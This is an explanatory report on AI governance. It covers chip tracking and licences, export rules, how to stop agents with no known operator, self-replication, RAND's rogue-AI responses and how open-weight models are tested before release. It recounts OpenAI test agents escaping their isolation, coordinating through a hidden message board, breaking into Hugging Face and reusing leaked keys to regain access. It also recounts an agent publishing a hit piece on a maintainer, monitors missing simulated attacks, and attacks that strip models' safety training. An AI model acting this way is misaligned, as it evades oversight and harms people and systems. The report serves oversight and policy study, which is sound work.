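Suppose a company registers a chip in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore should get a reply from the chip within a few milliseconds. If someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 38 milliseconds. A busy network can also delay a reply, so a slow one would justify an inspection but would not prove smuggling. A quick reply is much better evidence that the chip is still nearby, unless someone has extracted its key and is using it on another machine in Singapore.

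The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to detect smuggling. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could be a location signal, an inspection or a statement from the company that has the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them.

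Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. This goes beyond what existed when Barnett and colleagues made their ratings, but they warn that software may be easier to defeat than controls built into the hardware.

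The bill has weaknesses too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" rather than random inspections, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also objects that the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points come from the bill's text. The requirement covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help to find a cluster in the United States.

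*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would stop Nvidia, for at least 18 months, from selling chips as powerful as its Blackwell generation to China. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

### How an operating licence would work

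A location check only shows the authorities where a chip is. With an operating licence, the chip would slow down or stop unless the authorities kept renewing the licence.

The authority would send the owner a licence, a digitally signed file that named the chip and gave an expiry date. A secure part of the chip would check the signature and let the chip run at full speed until that date. Before issuing the next licence, the authority could ask where the chip was and who was using it. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the chip could check and apply the licence offline. The owner of an isolated machine, such as a military one, could receive each new licence by physical delivery.

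Suppose licences last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates. If the authority stopped renewing them, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. With daily licences, all the chips would stop within a day, but a technical failure at the authority could shut down hospitals and banks just as quickly.

Because the licence applies to a whole chip, refusing to renew it would stop Kimi K3 and everything else the owner was running on that chip. To stop only K3, the chip would have to detect it, and a list of forbidden files would miss compressed or retrained versions. A list of approved files would work better, because an altered model would not be on it. But then every company that fine-tuned a model for its own use would need the authority's approval to run it.

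Nobody appears to sell AI chips with such licences. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor around the chip to enforce rules that its owner could not change. Existing secure hardware can do some of this, but it is mostly found in ordinary processors, which run AI models more slowly than GPUs. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites tests of DeepSeek's models in which GPUs were on average 12 times as fast. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Each chip would have to show its licence before it could connect.

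Old chips would remain outside such a scheme for years. If the world's computing power grew tenfold in two years and every new chip needed a licence, the old chips would provide at most a tenth of the total. That might be too little for many secret frontier training runs, particularly if the chips were scattered, but it would be more than enough to run published models.

### What cloud companies can check

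A cloud company can already cut off a customer without special chips, provided it knows who the customer is. To find out, it can run checks like those a bank runs when someone opens an account. The company confirms who the customer is and who owns it, asks whether the customer will resell the computing power, and adds up how much the customer rents at all sites. It has to repeat these checks from time to time, because a customer can change owners or start serving someone else.

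The authorities can then tell cloud companies whom not to serve, or how much computing power to allow. This works better for preventing training than for preventing the use of a particular model. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for three months is easy to notice, but one that rents 32 looks like thousands of others. Power use and network traffic can help to distinguish training from inference, but they are much less likely to show whether a customer is running K3 or a lawful model of similar size.

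A dishonest cloud company can also defeat the system. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. A criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026.

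### The American rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls generally covered shipping chips but not renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

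A new rule, in force since 19 November, largely ends this. BIS (2026) said that its purpose was to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries anywhere.
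- Power is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that work together as one count together.
- The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.
- Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

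Data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users, according to ABC News.

An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than a tenth of what a small frontier training run needs, but it is enough to run 23 copies of K3. A foreign data centre could therefore let Chinese companies use existing models on a modest scale without a licence. The rule does not restrict an American host that runs K3 for American customers.

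The same rule formally removed ECCN 4E091, the unused export category for closed model weights. American export policy now relies more on controlling hardware.

Companies reacted before the 90 days were up. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. By early December, Nvidia had told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, banks had paused related loans, and customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that research firm's findings.

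### What slower releases would change

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's worst-case forecast, and Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate the harm if it hoped for a softer rule.

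Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One of the sources partly attributed the delay to American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The effects of the two measures are hard to separate, since both make it more expensive to catch up.

If the forecast is right, open-weight models could fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had an initial lag of 64 days, which would grow to about eight months if nobody published a better open-weight model for six months after its release, and to about 14 months if nobody did for a year. Releases from other developers, or smaller updates from Moonshot, would probably shorten the lag. A longer lag would give defenders and governments more time to respond to each new ability.

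The rule does not affect published models such as K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Chinese developers might use its threshold to keep offering them abroad. SemiAnalysis expects that these developers may train new models in China and run them in foreign data centres.

### Smuggling, scattered training and better algorithms

Smuggling has already weakened chip controls. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, too few for a typical frontier training run. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is 750,000 to a million chips, enough for several of the largest training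 runs at once.

Defenders of chip controls can reply that smuggled chips are more expensive, lack manufacturer support and are harder to gather in one place. Moonshot would hardly expect such long delays if it could easily replace its rented chips with smuggled ones. Smuggling makes the controls slower to take effect and easier to evade, but they evidently still have some effect.

Distributed training is another way round these controls. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before sharing a summary with the others, so slower connections are enough. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 companies, staying below the American threshold at every one, and have 14,000 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, but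 for it to apply, each company would have to realise that it was part of the same project.

Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, since each site needs room for at least part of the model. A strict limit would also make it harder to run large published models in secret. Governments could also lower the number of chips such a cluster may contain. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of data that sites exchange, and intelligence agencies could look for the people involved. But each of these measures would affect a larger number of ordinary users, and a skilled developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

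Better algorithms are a more lasting problem because they reduce the number of chips that training needs. If governments left clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, training that takes 100,000 chips today would fit within that limit in roughly two to eight years, at the rates of progress Barnett cites.

Efficiency also makes models easier to run. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, people can get the same performance with a quarter to three-eighths of the memory. Chip restrictions may encourage more work on efficiency. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers may also put more money into domestic chips, which American rules could not control as easily.

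Barnett proposes restricting research on more capable AI and interviewing the relatively few people able to do it. This might delay such AI, but compliance would be difficult to verify, especially in secret state laboratories. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve far less.

### Surveillance and power over the chips

Some of these measures would be very intrusive. Barnett and colleagues' list includes tracking researchers' locations and monitoring their computers, and they admit that the measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require even more intrusion. This is plausible if governments would otherwise have to search for every small cluster that can run a published model. It is less convincing to someone who doubts that any model will become that dangerous.

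Technical design could reduce the intrusion. A secure chip might confirm that a training run had stayed below the legal limit without revealing the data, the model or the customer's purpose. If governments did not trust such reports, they could demand to see the work itself. As a last resort, Barnett says, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, although everyone would lose the chips' useful work.

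Operating licences also let whoever signs them turn off other people's machines. A government might use that power in a trade dispute, and an attacker who stole the signing key might be able to disable chips or license smuggled ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* proposes dividing the power, for example by requiring several states to agree on any change to the rules and having regional bodies check compliance. It also proposes restricting a chip that misses a check-in instead of shutting it off immediately. Divided control is safer for chip owners, but it makes an emergency shutdown slower and lets a few reluctant states block one.

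### Whether restricting weights pushes use out of sight

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that governments should shift their attention from weights to hardware. If people cannot legally get a good open-weight model, it says, many will turn to informal copies, foreign hosts or smuggled equipment, where nobody can monitor them. Restrictions would also make most countries more dependent on a few foreign companies, because they cannot train a frontier model themselves. With subsidised, monitored cloud services, fewer of these users would go unmonitored. With secure hardware, people could share weights freely while the chips recorded how the weights were used.

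The evidence that restrictions drive use into hiding is mixed. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is evidence that people break workplace bans, but not that a ban on weights would increase dangerous use. The paper's other main example, chip smuggling, is at least as strong an argument against controlling hardware as against restricting weights. A restriction can also reduce total use by more than the amount it pushes into hiding, as happened with Tornado Cash.

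The case for controlling chips and data centres is stronger for models that people have already published. A new ban would not remove existing copies, but hosts that operate openly can keep records and refuse suspicious customers. If a model has not been released, keeping its weights private still prevents copies that later hardware rules could not reliably control.

The paper's own proposals do not fully separate the two approaches. The paper proposes starting with three rules for secure chips: a signed record of every large training run, regular check-ins, and a requirement that the most capable models run only on approved installations. The last rule would stop people from freely running a downloaded frontier model, which would restrict open weights in practice. It would not cover smaller models, including those with their safety training removed, and many smaller models already run on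 laptops without secure chips.

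## How could an AI agent with no known operator be stopped?

Even if nobody knows who runs an AI agent, people can stop it by cutting off something it needs, such as its accounts or its access to a model. The agent may start again if it or its operator (the person or organisation that set it running) finds a replacement. A known operator can turn the agent off directly, but even that can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of the research model behind an attack on Hugging Face.

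That attack is also the best-documented case, because both companies published accounts of it and independent researchers read the agents' transcripts. The clearest case of an agent with an anonymous operator, from February 2026, rests mainly on the victim's blog and an unverified statement. The evidence on agents that keep themselves running with no operator at all comes from laboratory tests, and the results conflict.

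### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on very hard tasks left notes for each other on an internal server, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged notes on this server between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack.

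OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | The server has crashed; OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
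| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the test and connects it to the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the model's whole family and locked away the weights |
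| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Revoking the credentials on 5 July worked only briefly because OpenAI resumed the tests two days later and the agents found another flaw in the rebuilt server. On 19 July, agents running a different research model came across keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

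The victim of an attack can shut an AI agent out of its computers without knowing who operates the agent, but only someone with control over the agent's model or machines can turn it off. Hugging Face protected itself from attacking agents without knowing their model or operator. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But the agents were still running at OpenAI, and over the next six days they broke further into OpenAI's systems.

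### OpenAI's new shutdown procedure

Before the attack, OpenAI closely monitored only what it considered its riskiest work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. The monitors check an agent's written reasoning and actions, and page staff about serious problems. If the staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

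This rule reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown possible without a human decision in severe cases.

A thirty-minute response would have been fast enough here, since the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from this attack, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's fixes.

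An automatic shutdown cannot stop behaviour that its monitor misses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. The monitors never caught half of the attacks, and caught only eight every time. Anthropic also found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so such breaches are not confined to OpenAI.

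### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the library's code on GitHub. Willison (2026) writes that the account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, a freely available program for running AI agents. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent published a roughly 1,100-word post attacking him.

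At first, nobody knew who ran the agent. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. GitHub's records showed that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and posted the hit piece eight hours in. Meanwhile, it kept submitting code to other projects.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh later quoted on The Shamblog, the operator calls the agent a social experiment in writing scientific software and denies ordering or reading the attack post. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

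The operator could have shut the agent down at any time but left it running for those six days. After complaints about the post, the operator only told it to "act more professional". Any one of the model companies could have refused its requests, but the agent could still have used the others' models. GitHub was better placed to stop it, because the agent's code, comments and blog posts all went through its GitHub account. Shambaugh could only ask the operator to turn the agent off, and he asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account soon went quiet, but the agent could have continued under another name.

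Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. If someone did direct the attack, turning off the agent would not stop that person from starting another.

### What an agent needs, and how to take it away

An agent needs a model, a machine to run its program, credentials for the services it uses, and usually money. Different organisations supply these, and each can refuse.

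**Model access.** An agent can't choose its next step if its model provider stops answering its requests. The operator can respond by switching providers, as the matplotlib agent's operator was already doing, or by running a small open-weight model at home. A victim may not know which provider to ask. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it could not tell whether the agents were using a closed model or an open-weight one.

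**Machines.** A cloud company can shut down the machine that runs the agent's program, and chip licences, if they existed, could stop machines whose owners refused to cooperate. But an OpenClaw agent keeps its instructions and memory in ordinary text files, so an operator with a copy can restart it on another machine in minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived machines and moved their control channel between public services, so shutting down any one machine or channel would have achieved little.

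**Credentials.** A service can cancel the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let an agent into an account. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that does this for a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It works on credentials that the company manages. The agents in July found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and also got into four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026). Each of those services had to cancel its own credentials.

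A bank or payment company can freeze the account that pays for an agent's model and machines. An agent whose operator has lost interest may stop by itself when a bill goes unpaid. But an agent on a home computer costs its owner little more than electricity, and a thief can run one on somebody else's account. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the security company Sysdig on an attack that used stolen cloud credentials to access AI models.

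An agent stops if it loses all access to any one of the four things it needs, but every substitute makes that less likely. Suppose an agent has one supplier for each need, and investigators have an independent, 50% chance of persuading each supplier to cut it off. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If the agent has five possible suppliers for each need, all five must cut it off to deny it that need. The chance of this is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for each need, and the chance of stopping the agent falls to 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴, or 12%.

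If only one of the four needs still has a single supplier, the chance of stopping the agent is 55%. Investigators should therefore start with the supplier that would be hardest for the agent to replace. For the matplotlib agent, that was probably GitHub, although to keep it out, GitHub would have had to recognise the agent if it opened a new account.

### Identifiers and registries

A victim often cannot tell whom to ask for help. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim can see what the agent did and which accounts it used, while the model's provider knows which customer and session were behind it. Divided evidence also makes human attackers hard to identify, but agents act faster and can cause harm that no operator intended. Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case only by sharing what each had found. In files the agents had stored on another company's service, OpenAI found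 two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

The paper proposes a standard way for a victim to send a provider evidence of what an agent did, so the provider can quickly trace those actions to the session responsible. Operators would not have to identify themselves all the time. Such a system would have helped Hugging Face, but it depends on a provider that keeps records. An agent that uses an open-weight model on its owner's computer has no such provider.

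Another approach is to give each agent an identifier, a code that links it to a responsible person. Under *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a user first proves, without revealing a name, that a real legal person stands behind the account, then records the link between that account and the agent on a blockchain. To stop a harmful agent, the authorities would still need a lawful way to learn that person's name or contact them.

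A registry lists AI agents so that people and programs can find them and confirm what they are, but it does not give anyone the power to turn them off. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five existing approaches. The earliest registries were simple files on an agent's own website that gave its name, address and abilities. Newer ones add digital signatures so that others can check these details.

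*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending registration to an agent's copies. The organisation deploying an agent would decide in advance whether the agent may copy itself, how many times, and on which models and machines, because copying happens too fast for anyone to approve each copy. The organisation could be liable for what unregistered copies did, and registered agents could have a duty to report any unregistered agents they encountered.

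Someone who wants to hide an agent will not register it. A registration system could still make such an agent less useful if GitHub and similar services refused agents without a valid identifier. Hadfield's proposed register of models similarly relies on buyers to refuse unlisted models. But the agents in July used real people's credentials, so a service that checked identifiers only for accounts labelled as agents might have taken them for human users.

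The law gives services little reason to make these checks. *AI Identity* (2026) found that, as of April, no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents and the United States had no federal law on their identity. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and traceable, and that require platforms to enforce this.

### Agents that run without an operator

Autonomous replication means an agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers without a person's help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that such an agent might also ignore limits on its resources or hide its actions.

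How hard the copies would be to stop depends on what the agent copied. If it copied only its program, instructions and memory, every copy would still need access to a model, and a provider could cut off every copy that used its models. If it also copied the model's weights, no provider could cut the copies off, but each would need a machine large enough to run the weights, and few machines can run a model the size of Kimi K3. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached dozens of its machines but still depended on models at OpenAI, so OpenAI was able to stop them.

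*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. Of the two 2025 studies it examined, one found weak signs that models could replicate, while the other tested the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, such as having to obtain resources and avoid detection.

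A later experiment suggests that the ability is growing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) found that open-weight models could break into simple test computers and copy themselves there, and that the leading closed models succeeded more often. Real networks are usually better defended, and their owners may notice an intruder. According to the paper, current models may also have no lasting motive to replicate. But a person could supply the motive by telling an agent to spread.

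If an agent did spread this way, nobody could order or persuade an operator to turn it off. Independent copies might also lack a shared control system like the one police used against Emotet, so defenders would have to find and clear each machine.

### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, considers an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI outside human control is spreading around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose three responses that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

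The United States could detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken it tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 of them. The explosions could also wreck the power grids people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate.

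Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- **Stop the routing of traffic.** This would need the cooperation of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States.
- **Shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory that would work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
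- **Disconnect cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some of the rest.

Any of these would do great economic harm, since hospitals, banks and governments depend on the internet. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and organise that work without the internet.

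The last option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both ideas are speculative. A sophisticated rogue AI might defeat the tools, and the tools might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. The study does not cover narrower measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer expects would usually be better if officials knew where the AI was running. This conclusion about reliability therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, not to an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh.

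### What officials lacked in RAND's exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, participants first had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were spreading through the world's computer systems.

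Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, and some of these responses were incompatible. So they considered it very important to find the source quickly. The real attack on Hugging Face suggests how hard this could be. OpenAI discovered only nine days after the first break-in that its own agents were involved, even though it had been running them the whole time.

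Participants said that before such a crisis, the government would need a way to rapidly analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. These are opinions from an invented scenario, not measurements of what would work. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the exercise.

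## What can be done before release, or once withdrawal has failed?

Before release, a developer can test how dangerous its model is with the safeguards removed, then decide whether to publish the weights, limit access or wait. After release, others can only make misuse harder and limit the damage. Safeguards built into the weights do not yet help much, because undoing the best one measured so far costs less than $100. In hacking, open-weight models have taken roughly four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, which gives defenders time to fix a lot of software but not to replace old equipment or pass new laws.

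### Why the decision comes before release

A developer can correct a mistake with a closed model by switching it off. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model will cause $10 million of harm a week. If the developer keeps the model closed and can stop it after a week, the expected harm is $500,000. If it publishes the weights and people use them for a year, the expected harm is $26 million. The developer therefore needs to be much surer that the model is safe before publishing the weights than before releasing a closed model.

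Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, not by how it behaves at release. Most users could not remove the safeguards themselves, but a professional team can do it once and post the result for everyone else to download.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how reliably the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. They retrained gpt-oss themselves at OpenAI before the company released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

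Researchers first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying. The model then refused almost no such requests, and its general ability hardly declined.

Next they tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory instructions that another model had added errors to. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security competition challenges, in which players break into software to find a hidden piece of text.

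The biology training worked better. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one in-house test and scored lower than o3 on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

The hacking training barely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

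A model reaches OpenAI's "High" risk level for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. The company then published the weights.

This test was much harder than checking for refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The result could also go out of date, because attackers can apply later training methods to the same weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better tools and more training data might have produced a more dangerous model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators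 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

OpenAI also relied partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. It found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. This argument is reasonable for one release but poor for a long series. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases raise the danger by 63%, even though no single developer adds much. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about this.

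### Stages, tiers and delay

Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested it first, then more people got access over the internet, and Z.AI published the weights last. Z.AI could have cancelled the release at any point before that final stage.

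Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had already promised a date for publishing the weights.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes permanent tiers instead. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Models for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. The most capable models would be available only to approved organisations, which could not download the weights. An independent body would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a mediocre model that could acquire resources by itself might still be placed in the top tier.

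Tiers would work poorly if each developer chose its own. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that the United States admit any model to its market, open or closed, only after it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already screens models before developers offer them to the public, though mainly for political content. An American rule could keep a model that failed the tests off American hosts, but a foreign developer could still publish it.

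A developer can also delay a release until defenders are ready, as Anthropic did by limiting its Mythos models to selected organisations. The framework from Tse and colleagues supports this, because the level of danger it accepts depends partly on how well society can withstand an attack. The same model could be too dangerous to publish in January but acceptable in December, if people had fixed the flaws it could exploit. But the delay protects people only until another developer publishes an equivalent model.

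### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

A safeguard built into a model's weights is copied along with them, unlike a separate filter, which the user can switch off. One way to build such a safeguard is to train the model to resist tampering. The developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and searched through 40 settings for each attack. At least one attack made every model highly compliant with harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test by no more than 10%. They also note that researchers who propose defences often report resistance to thousands of retraining steps (small adjustments of the weights), but that outside testers break the best defences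 within several hundred. A newer method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also slows harmful retraining without preventing it.

Developers can instead try to remove a dangerous skill after training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested this at the AI company Reflection, using Perl programming as a harmless stand-in. Changing a single layer of the model reduced its Perl ability without much damage to its other skills, but retraining on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Broader changes often damaged the model's ability in another language, Bash, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability.

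The most durable method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text without certain biology documents. They used another model to list suspicious terms. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents in the main training phase. The models did badly on questions related to biological weapons, but filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects.

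These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the protection also survived retraining on ordinary text, so a company adapting the model for its own work would be unlikely to undo it by accident.

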